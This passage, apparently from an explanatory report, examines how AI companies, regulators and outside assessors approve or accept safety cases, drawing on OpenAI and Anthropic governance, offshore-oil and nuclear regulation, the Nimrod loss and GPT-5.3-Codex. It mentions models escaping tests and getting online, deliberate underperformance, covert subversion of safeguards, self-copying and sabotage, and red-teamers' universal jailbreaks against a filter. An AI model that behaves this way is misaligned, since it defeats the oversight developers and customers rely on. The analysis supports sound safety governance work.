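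Under one procedure, the training team has to reply to the dissenting report, which includes a separate assessment of the risk. The safety case then goes to several senior leaders, including the head of the research department or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the training run. The leaders in charge of the run are responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. Internal overseers, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

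Three reviewers who can each veto a model are much more likely to catch a fatal flaw than one, if they work independently. If each has a 60% chance of spotting the flaw, the chance that at least one does is 94% (1 − 0.4^3). But people read less carefully when they think that others are checking. If each reviewer's chance drops to 25%, the chance that at least one spots the flaw is 58%, slightly below the 60% for one careful reviewer. A company can reduce this danger by making each reviewer responsible for a particular part of the case and having them write down their views before hearing the others'.

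Performance reviews that penalize a leader for an incident could give that leader a reason to prevent it, but also a reason to downplay it if it happens. A lot depends on how much credit the same leader gets for finishing the run on time.

A veto also shows only objections. If all three leaders let a run go ahead, one may be convinced by the safety case while another thinks it is 60% likely to be right and the run is worth the risk, but the record would not show this difference.

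OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into effect when it published them. Its November account covers three stages: research, use by staff, and release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. The company can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. An auditor could check the 35-second limit much more easily than how seriously a vice president took a dissenting report.

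### Who approves a release

OpenAI relies on its *Preparedness Framework* for releases, and OpenAI (2026) described it in May as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the April 2025 version, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision after advice from the company's Safety Advisory Group of senior staff. The board can reverse that decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group's report, adds that OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept full control over safety and security when the company restructured. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety document, so the approval rules may soon change.

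The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to approve a model. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence behind it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, also from 2025, requires a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that has reached one of the framework's capability thresholds.

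| | Who decides | What they have in front of them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, release (2025) | The chief executive or a delegate | Reports on abilities and safeguards, and the advisory group's recommendation |
| OpenAI, training run (2026) | Several senior leaders, each with a veto | The safety case, the dissenting report and the team's reply |
| Anthropic, release (2025) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A report on the model's abilities, with comments from experts |
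| Google DeepMind, release (2025) | A corporate governance body | A safety case |

Companies often revise their safety policies, and Anthropic has since rewritten its own, so anyone judging an approval needs the version in force when the approval was given. Accountability has become more definite over time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older overview, describes companies that intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

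One or two named people are easier to hold to account than a committee, because an investigator can ask them what they believed and why they went ahead. A committee whose members can veto a decision is better at stopping a bad one. A company can get both advantages by requiring each committee member to give a separate written reason for approval.

### What the approvers hear

None of these procedures works well if bad news doesn't reach the people who decide. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped from their tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible so the company could release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

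David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and thinks the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care.

OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny wrongdoing and argue that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but such fear would weaken the evidence that approvers rely on.

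A director usually takes some comfort from hearing no objections. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that M's test has a serious flaw, and that if it does, one of the testers knows. If that tester would speak up 90% of the time, silence should cut her doubt to 1.1%:

0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 0.011

If fear makes the chance of speaking up only 20%, silence leaves her doubt at 8.2%, barely lower than before. A silent meeting would look the same to her whether or not the testers were afraid. She can get better evidence by asking each tester privately for the strongest reason not to release M, which makes objecting part of the job.

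### Whether a company can believe a report

Many announcements describe what a company believes about its model, though only some of its staff may believe it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert allows for this in her account of group belief, which says that a group believes a claim when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. For example, a poetry discussion group can settle on an interpretation that no member privately holds. A member who later contradicts it without saying "personally, I think" can expect a rebuke from the others.

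K. Brad Wray replied in *Collective Belief and Acceptance* (2001) that what Gilbert calls group belief is acceptance, because a group adopts its view to serve its goals and individuals can't choose their beliefs for that sort of reason. Gilbert answered that group belief needn't share every feature of individual belief.

Jennifer Lackey raises a stronger objection. She imagines a tobacco company whose directors all know smoking is harmful but agree, for financial reasons, that the company's position will be that it isn't. On Gilbert's account, the company believes smoking is harmless, so it isn't lying when it says so in its advertisements. That can't be right, and Wray's description fits the case much better, because the company has adopted a position that none of its directors believes.

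A company can also reach such a position honestly. Suppose three directors vote on three premises of M's safety case: that the test brought out M's best performance, that customers' networks are as hard to attack as the test network, and that the monitor would stop an intrusion. Each director doubts a different premise, so each premise passes by two votes to one. If the company then accepts the conclusion that follows from all three, it accepts a claim that none of its directors believes. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule that treats all voters alike and all propositions alike can always produce consistent group judgements, so this sort of conflict is hard to avoid.

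Approvers can accept every premise of an argument even though none of them believes its top-level claim. Safety cases are especially prone to this because different teams often approve different parts. The company should ask each approver about the top-level claim as well as the premises. If all the premises pass but nobody believes the top-level claim, the company should stop and compare the approvers' doubts.

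The sentence "the company accepts the claim about M" can accurately describe what the company will do, but it is poor evidence that the claim is true. To judge whether it is true, a reader needs to know what the people closest to the tests believe and how confident they are.

### Arguing for a claim without believing it

Researchers don't always believe the conclusions they publish, and *Scientific Conclusions Need Not Be Accurate, Justified, or Believed by their Authors*, by Dang and Bright, argues that they needn't. One of its examples is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued in print from 1907 to 1912 that X-rays consist of particles. The evidence at the time was against him, and in a private letter of 1910 he called the idea only the best model available and said he had "no right to claim more". An experiment in 1912 proved him wrong. Dang and Bright think he did nothing improper,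 because science advances when different people develop and defend different ideas, including unlikely ones.

They exclude scientists' statements to policy-makers, which have to meet a different standard. Readers of a physics journal know that a new paper may be wrong and that rivals will attack it, but a minister who reads a report on climate change expects the settled view of the field.

A director who reads a safety case is much more like the minister, because she may have no rival case to compare it with and will act on it within days. So an engineer who thinks M is probably holding back shouldn't write "M cannot carry out an intrusion" just because the case depends on that premise. The engineer could still publish a paper for other researchers that argues for an explanation of M's failures she only half believes.

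The writer of a dissenting report has more freedom, because readers know her job is to find the best objections. She doesn't mislead them by pressing an objection she thinks is only 20% likely to be right, but she should state that probability in the report because the director needs it to decide.

### Staff who doubt that a model is safe

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. The report relies on more than two dozen sources. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks are.

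OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In August, according to Axios, Anthropic had argued that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean forty people or a thousand. The report doesn't show that either company has accepted a safety claim against the views of its staff, because the doubts are about releasing models that are still unreleased. But both companies use unreleased models internally, and somebody had to approve that. If employees doubt that anyone can control these models, their doubts apply to internal use too.

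An approver shouldn't let a staff vote decide the matter, since most employees haven't seen the test logs and some may be repeating what they heard from colleagues. Those who have seen the logs are worth asking individually. Suppose M's company privately asks its ten testers how likely the claim about M is to be true, and the median answer is 0.70. The engineer's estimate of 0.856 met the 0.80 required for internal use, but 0.70 doesn't. Before approving anything, the director should find out what the testers know that the engineer doesn't. She may reasonably stay with 0.856 if the lower figure reflects only a general dislike of the product, but not if three testers independently mention the same problem with the prompts.

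### What to write above the signature

Most approval forms have room for a name, a date and the word "approved". A signatory should also have to state whether she believes each claim, assumes it for a limited purpose, or has decided to act on it. Her answers may differ within the same report, as in this example for the trial of M.

| Claim | Kind of acceptance | What the director writes |
|---|---|---|
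| M failed all 300 attempts | Belief | "I believe this and would put it at 99%. An auditor checked the logs." |
| M will attempt about 50 intrusions during the trial if it misbehaves at all | Working assumption | "We use this figure only to study how many staff the monitoring team needs. Nobody has tested it." |
| M succeeds in fewer than 1 attempt in 100 | Decision to act | "I would bet on this at two to one. I approve a one-month trial with twenty customers because I can switch M off within minutes." |

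The director should give her confidence in each belief and the evidence for it, and say where she is deferring to someone else. She should state the purpose of each assumption and who checks it. A decision to act needs the most explanation, because it depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. At odds of two to one, her confidence is 0.67, so under the rule for acting she can approve the trial only if the loss from a false claim would be less than twice the gain from a true one. She should record her estimates of both, including losses to the customers.

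A company lawyer may object that if M breaks into a customer's network, the customer's lawyers will quote the director's 0.67 in court. To protect herself, the director might then claim a belief she doesn't hold, and the form would have made things worse. This could happen, but it is less likely if every signatory has to give a number on every approval, because an honest 0.67 would then look normal. A director who weighed the risk and wrote down her reasons is also in a better position than one who signed "approved" and can't explain why.

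When several people sign, each should complete the statement before seeing the others'. The minutes might then record that the company decided to act on the claim about M, that two of the five signatories believe it, and that the head of security gives it a probability of 0.55 and agreed to act on it only because the trial is short.

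## What acceptance by a regulator or outside assessor means

In some industries, a company needs a public authority, as well as its own signatories, to accept its safety case before work can start. The authority's acceptance is a legal act, and the law specifies what the authority must be satisfied of, which may be much weaker than the claim that the system is safe. AI law in Europe and the United States doesn't yet require this acceptance, so assessors invited by the companies do much of the outside checking.

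### Offshore oil in Britain

Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, nobody may operate an oil or gas production platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The regulator is the Health and Safety Executive acting jointly with a government minister. The operator normally has to send them the case at least six months before starting operations.

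The case must contain enough detail to show that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, has assessed how likely and serious each one is, and has taken or will take suitable measures to control it. It must also show that the operator's management system is adequate to ensure compliance with safety law. The operator only has to cover what it could reasonably be expected to address when it submits the case.

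British offshore rules have defined accepting a safety case as notifying the operator that the Health and Safety Executive is satisfied with the case for health and safety made in it. The Executive is therefore judging an argument, and its guidance describes acceptance as a judgement that the arrangements in the case, taken as a whole, are likely to achieve compliance with the law. The Executive doesn't have to be satisfied that the operator will comply in every detail, and the operator remains responsible for safety.

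An acceptance can therefore be correct even if the platform turns out to be dangerous. Suppose an inspector accepts a case that describes a good fire detection system, and a year later the crew switch off half the detectors because of false alarms. The inspector was right to accept the case, but the platform no longer matches it.

The inspector also relies on other people's checks. The operator must appoint an independent verifier to examine the equipment that prevents major accidents. It must consider the verifier's reservations before declaring that its list of this equipment and its plans for maintaining it are suitable. The regulations count a verifier as independent only if she has never been responsible for anything she examines and is far enough from the management concerned to stay objective.

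British nuclear regulators give permission for particular steps. An operator with a site licence may still need the Office for Nuclear Regulation's consent to restart a reactor after a long maintenance shutdown, as with the cracked graphite. Before consenting, inspectors examine a sample of the safety case, concentrating on what matters most for safety. Their consent lets the operator restart that reactor but doesn't certify the parts of the case they didn't examine.

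### Australia, and what "satisfied" means

Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA (2023), assesses a safety case against the safety regulations. It has 90 days to accept a new case, reject it or tell the operator that it can't decide yet. AI companies could use that last option too, because a board that must approve or refuse a case by a deadline will be tempted to approve one it only partly understands.

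NOPSEMA's lead assessor judges the case on the submission, including the documents on how the operator consulted its workforce and any further written information NOPSEMA requests. The operator owns the safety case, and after accepting it, NOPSEMA inspects whether the operator follows it. According to NOPSEMA's *Safety case lifecycle management* (2025), the operator may carry out only the activities the case in force provides for. Under a similar rule, an M accepted for reading security logs couldn't later start testing customers' defences.

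An Australian case shows how an acceptance can fail in law. NOPSEMA had accepted an environment plan, which is a separate document from a safety case, for drilling by the gas company Santos. Dennis Tipakalippa, an elder from the Tiwi Islands, objected that Santos hadn't consulted his people. The judge set the acceptance aside, and the appeal judges unanimously agreed. According to a case note on AUSPUBLAW, an Australian public law blog, NOPSEMA could accept the plan only if it had lawfully reached a state of "reasonable satisfaction". The judges held that it hadn't, because Santos, and in turn NOPSEMA, had misunderstood the wording of the law.

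The court could reach this result without deciding whether the drilling would do any harm. It also follows that an official under such a law has less freedom than a company director, who can act on a claim she doubts if the benefits are large. An official who isn't satisfied that a plan meets the criteria has no power to accept it, however much the country needs the gas. In that respect official acceptance is closer to belief, but the belief is that a document meets certain criteria.

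How much should an acceptance reassure somebody else? That depends on how often the regulator turns down bad cases. Take the engineer's confidence of 0.856 in the claim about M, and suppose a regulator accepts 95% of reports whose claim is true and 30% of those whose claim is false. Its acceptance should raise her confidence to:

0.856 × 0.95 / (0.856 × 0.95 + 0.144 × 0.30) = 0.95

If the regulator accepted 80% of the false ones, her confidence should rise only to 0.88. If it accepted every report with the right headings, her confidence should stay at 0.856. Outsiders rarely know these rates, but they can ask how many cases the regulator has sent back and why.

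### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code's "acceptance" step is the developer's own decision about whether a risk is acceptable, not a regulator's decision about whether to accept the developer's report.

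For each of the main risks, the developer defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It then compares the model with the tiers, leaving a safety margin. It may go on developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

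The code requires a margin appropriate to the risk but doesn't give a figure for it. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model will become more capable after the assessment, that the elicitation was too weak, and that people will get round the safeguards.

Suppose M's company set a tier at a 1% success rate. The upper bound of 0.99% on M's success rate would leave almost no margin. If the company thought better tools might double that rate within six months, it would want a bound of 0.5%, which would take 598 failures in a row. It would also have to justify the factor of two, perhaps with data on how far earlier models improved after their tests. It would need a separate allowance for the chance that M deliberately underperformed.

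By the time the developer puts the model on the market, it must have sent a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report has to justify the finding that the risks are acceptable, describe the margin and list the conditions that would invalidate the justification. The developer doesn't have to wait for an answer before releasing the model. The AI Office uses the report to monitor whether the developer is following the code. It can ask for more information or evaluate the model itself, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

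A developer that hears nothing from the AI Office about its report can't claim that the office has accepted it. The Commission's finding in August 2025 that the code was adequate was a judgement about the rules, made before anyone had applied them to most of the models now on sale.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on publication. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, usually every three months.

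Nobody has to accept any of these documents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances, so what the staff believe has some legal weight. If M's company published "M cannot break into a company's network" while its own engineer assigned a probability of only 0.856 to a much narrower claim, the company would struggle to defend the statement as reasonable.

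New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As first passed, it would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law drops that ban and follows California's much more closely. Large developers must publish a framework and release reports, file a statement about the company with a new office in the state's financial regulator, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The law doesn't require the state to accept a model's safety case either.

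| | What the authority receives | Who has to accept it | Can work start without that acceptance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore oil, Britain | A safety case | The Health and Safety Executive and a minister | No |
| Offshore oil, Australia | A safety case | NOPSEMA | No |
| EU code of practice | A report on the model | Nobody, though the developer has to find the risks acceptable | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of risks from internal use; the rest is published | Nobody | Yes |
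| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | A statement about the company and reports of incidents; the rest is published | Nobody | Yes |

The American approach has the advantage that a state office with few AI experts doesn't have to claim it can judge a safety case. The public gets the documents and can find the faults, but it sees only what the company chose to write, usually on the day of release. A filed report should change the engineer's 0.856 only to the extent that the threat of a penalty makes the company more careful.

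### What outside reviewers vouch for

Outside assessors supply some of the judgement that these laws leave out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessors who test a developer's safety claims with their own methods from those who add skills or staff that the developer lacks. Only the first kind gives readers much of a second opinion. OpenAI recommends that an evaluation report state the claim the test was designed to support, which would help readers tell the two kinds apart.

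An outside assessor's conclusion can be conditional, as in METR's August 2025 review of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR thought the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by greatly speeding up AI research, copying itself beyond human control or sabotaging its developers. It based this conclusion on the model's performance on METR's own software tasks and on OpenAI's assurances about things METR couldn't observe, such as how the company had trained the model. METR disclosed that it had relied on these assurances and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. In its review of Mythos 5.1, METR also disclosed that it had depended mainly on Anthropic's information.

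Readers should take such a review to mean "if what the company told us is right, then the risk is low". That is still useful, because an expert has checked that the conclusion follows from what the company said, and the company has made specific statements to people who may later find them to be false.

For M, a reviewer could honestly sign any of these statements, depending on what she had seen.

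| What she says | What she needs | What she takes on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| "The reported results give an upper bound of 0.99%" | The report | That the company made 300 attempts and all of them failed |
| "M failed all 300 attempts" | The full logs | That the logs are complete and come from the stated version of M |
| "We tried better prompts and M still failed" | M itself, and several weeks | That this is the version the company will release |

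A newspaper could describe all three as an independent review of M. The first takes an afternoon and would expose nothing but bad arithmetic.

Assessors can also decline to give an opinion. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo Research found no flagrant misalignment in early tests but saw the model often remark that it was being tested. Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment. This corresponds to NOPSEMA's "unable to decide", and readers learned more from it than they would have from a favourable verdict based on the same few days of testing.

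### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Embedded assessors work inside a company, where they can check some of what they would otherwise take on trust. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's controls, which nobody can examine by testing the model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded assessors verify or falsify specific safety claims the developer has made.

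In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that later that month the company published principles for such work, including time to fix problems before the findings are published. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but customers keep relying on the old claim in the meantime.

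OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks differ a good deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date and to set its own priorities within that run. METR had already stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and reported gaps in it. Goodfire will study the inside of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

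Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept internal, and read their unedited reasoning. They can also see selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts and safety case documents. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. The company covers the computing costs, but Transluce takes no payment. Transluce says the access isn't comparable to an employee's.

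Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, so the public can't infer anything about their safety from a report that mentions no problems with them. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version, and its members will have much better grounds for believing the findings than anyone outside.

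Apollo Research agreed to send six people to OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential to the deal. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

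The rule on employees protects both OpenAI and readers from rumours, but it also means the public may never hear about a tester's worry that nobody can document. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

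By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what the agreement covered. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access and that discussions were continuing. Apollo had earlier said the pilot's terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

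One claim Apollo set out to test is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion (covertly working against their developers' safeguards) during internal use. Apollo could disprove this with a single clear transcript, however narrow its access. To give anyone much reason to believe it, Apollo would have to search a large share of what the models have done inside the company, which it can't do from one part of one model's training.

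## When one kind of acceptance is taken for another

Readers can misunderstand an assessor's findings even when she words them carefully. If she writes that she found no subversion in the part of a training run she saw, a customer may conclude that the company's models never attempt it. People make such mistakes in good faith, because "we accept the report" can mean that they believe a claim, assume it or have decided to act on it. The best-documented example is the safety case for a British military aircraft.

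### An assumption becomes the conclusion

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. According to Haddon-Cave's *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), the crew couldn't reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic fire extinguisher. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board.

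Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss for the government and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a very hot pipe. The design flaws responsible dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989, so all were present when work on the aircraft's safety case began in 2001.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team finished it in 2005. Another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the review's executive summary, describes a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

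BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The hazard that destroyed XV230, a fire around the hot pipe, was both open and unclassified. At meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards were still open. QinetiQ signed the work off even though nobody there had read the company's reports. The ministry's team then assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated the fatal one "Tolerable".

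People who already thought the aircraft was safe treated an open fire hazard as paperwork to complete, whereas people who doubted it would have investigated. Nobody had to argue for the assumption that the aircraft was safe, and it became the conclusion, which four years of work appeared to support.

Thirty years of safe flying was real evidence, but much of it came from different conditions. The aircraft had carried permanent refuelling equipment for only about half that time, and by 2005 they were older and flying more missions. There had also been warnings, including a hot-air duct that ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004. In 1998, a review team had reported that low staffing and declining experience were affecting safety. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, records that officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive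 comment".

A reader can often spot this confusion by picking an open item in a safety case and asking whether the top-level claim would change if that item turned out badly. If it wouldn't, the claim never depended on that evidence. Another sign is a recommendation for "further work" that nobody has been assigned to do.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave recalls that he wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that their writers would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered the idea and rejected it. A new name would probably have changed little, since the Nimrod's safety case already had a list of hazards and the people who approved it didn't read it properly. Giving somebody the job of showing that the aircraft was unsafe would have helped more, as Leveson's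 worry about confirmation bias suggests. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base would have been good candidates, but they had no part in the safety case and few of them knew it existed.

### "We found no evidence" becomes "it can't"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that "we do not yet have evidence" that the model has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company also admitted that it had no robust test for this ability and "had to lean on proxy evaluations".

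Five days later the wording was firmer. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on the proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. Nolan summarises OpenAI's position as a belief that the model "lacks this autonomy".

Each change is small, and a careful reader can still notice the uncertainty because Nolan also reports that OpenAI had no definitive test. But the difference mattered, because OpenAI said it did not need certain safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself since the model lacked autonomy. Having no evidence of an ability justifies that decision only if the tests would probably have found the ability. OpenAI also reported some evidence of autonomy in the same system card, writing that the model's performance on simulated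 networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

A well-run experiment can lead to the same confusion. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Of the 77 who could use AI models, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers could easily shorten this result to "AI doesn't help novices make viruses".

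The trial can't support that sentence. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, AI could be lowering that to 1.6% or raising it to 17%. A trial of this size would fail to detect a true doubling more than half the time. In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that AI models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The two results don't conflict, because answering questions is much easier than growing cells, but together they make "doesn't help" hard to defend.

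When a report says "no evidence" or "no significant difference", the reader should look for the smallest effect the test would probably have detected. If the report doesn't give it, the reader can't judge how good the test was at finding an effect.

### Permission becomes a finding of safety

OpenAI's spokesperson also told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had "completed our full testing and governance process". This describes procedure, but many readers will take it to mean that the testers found nothing seriously wrong.

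OpenAI had outside experts attack the filter meant to block dangerous requests and answers about hacking. In one exercise, they spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a safeguard on many different requests. They submitted 21 attempts, of which 6 worked on every test request and 14 worked on most. In another exercise, they found 132 cases that the filter should have blocked but didn't. OpenAI wrote that the jailbreaks "are not blocking and will be remediated".

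"Not blocking" here means the faults weren't serious enough to delay the release. Releasing the model could well have been a good decision, since OpenAI also trains it to refuse harmful requests and monitors accounts for misuse. But OpenAI made that decision knowing about the faults, and a customer who mistakes it for a clean test result will probably add too few protections of her own.

Approvers can prevent this confusion by separating the things a signature might mean. The Ministry of Defence's guidance lists approving a safety case's assumptions, removing its caveats and giving the final sign-off as separate topics. Another of the ministry's procedures defines different terms for different types of review and "sign off". An AI company could do the same by publishing, next to the word "approved", the faults the approvers knew about and why they went ahead.

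### A precaution becomes a finding of danger

Readers can also take a report to be more alarming than it is. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. Like Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4, this was a precaution. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported it on the day of the release, and The Decoder covered it too. The wording varied a good deal:

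| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card | "we cannot rule out the possibility" that the model reaches the threshold |
| Sam Altman on X | "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" |
| Goldman, describing OpenAI's view | The model "has crossed a new cybersecurity risk threshold" |
| The Decoder | A "High" rating that "the company says" is "precautionary" |

Goldman also quoted OpenAI's statement that it lacked "definitive evidence", so her readers had both versions. The stronger version is hardly her fault, because OpenAI's chief executive had left out the doubt.

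The evidence fully supported neither version. The model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, but the company calls this "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. It solved 80% of the scenarios on simulated networks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular that requires a model to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks.

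Exaggerating a danger can do harm, even if it makes people more careful. If later tests clear the model and the company removes the safeguards, it will appear to be breaking a promise. Readers may also miss a real change. When OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to "now believe" in its announcements about Astra, anyone who had taken the first phrase for a finding would have thought nothing had changed.

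### A claim moves to a new purpose

The labels on M's sessions were fine for sorting old logs but not for counting break-ins by its successor, and claims in published reports can go wrong in the same way. The experts who attacked the filter for GPT-5.3-Codex used earlier models, GPT-5.2-thinking at first and GPT-5.2-Codex by the end. OpenAI disclosed this, along with the fact that its rules about what to block had changed since the tests. It added that a newer model could change some results "but likely not significantly". Later in the same document, when OpenAI explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, it writes only that it has "carried out extensive red teaming and other tests".

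OpenAI may be right that the results carry over, since the filter is a separate program. But the filter has to screen what the new model writes, and the new model can write more capable attacks. A reader who starts with the later passage wouldn't know to ask whether the results carry over.

Scores can also mean something different when people use them for another purpose. GPT-5.2-thinking appeared to do worse than other models on one of OpenAI's biology tests because it refused or only partly answered 30% of the questions. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it counts refusals and partial answers as successes to avoid underestimating the model. Someone who used the published scores to rank the models by danger would get the wrong order.

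Claims also go out of date. METR (2026) calls the result of the trial with novices a "mid-2025 snapshot". A company that cites the trial in December 2026 to justify weaker filters on its latest model assumes that a year and a half of progress has not changed the result.

Writers can best prevent this confusion by saying what their evidence can't be used for. OpenAI does this when it discusses its monitoring of models used inside the company. It believes the monitoring provides some evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex has little tendency to misbehave, but warns in the same paragraph that the monitoring wouldn't be an adequate safeguard, because it happens after the event and so can't prevent harm.

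### Reading the verbs

A reader can usually detect any of the five confusions from the verb. For each key sentence, she can decide which kind of acceptance the verb supports and ask whether her decision needs a stronger one.

| Wording | What the writer is doing | What a reader can take from it |
|---|---|---|
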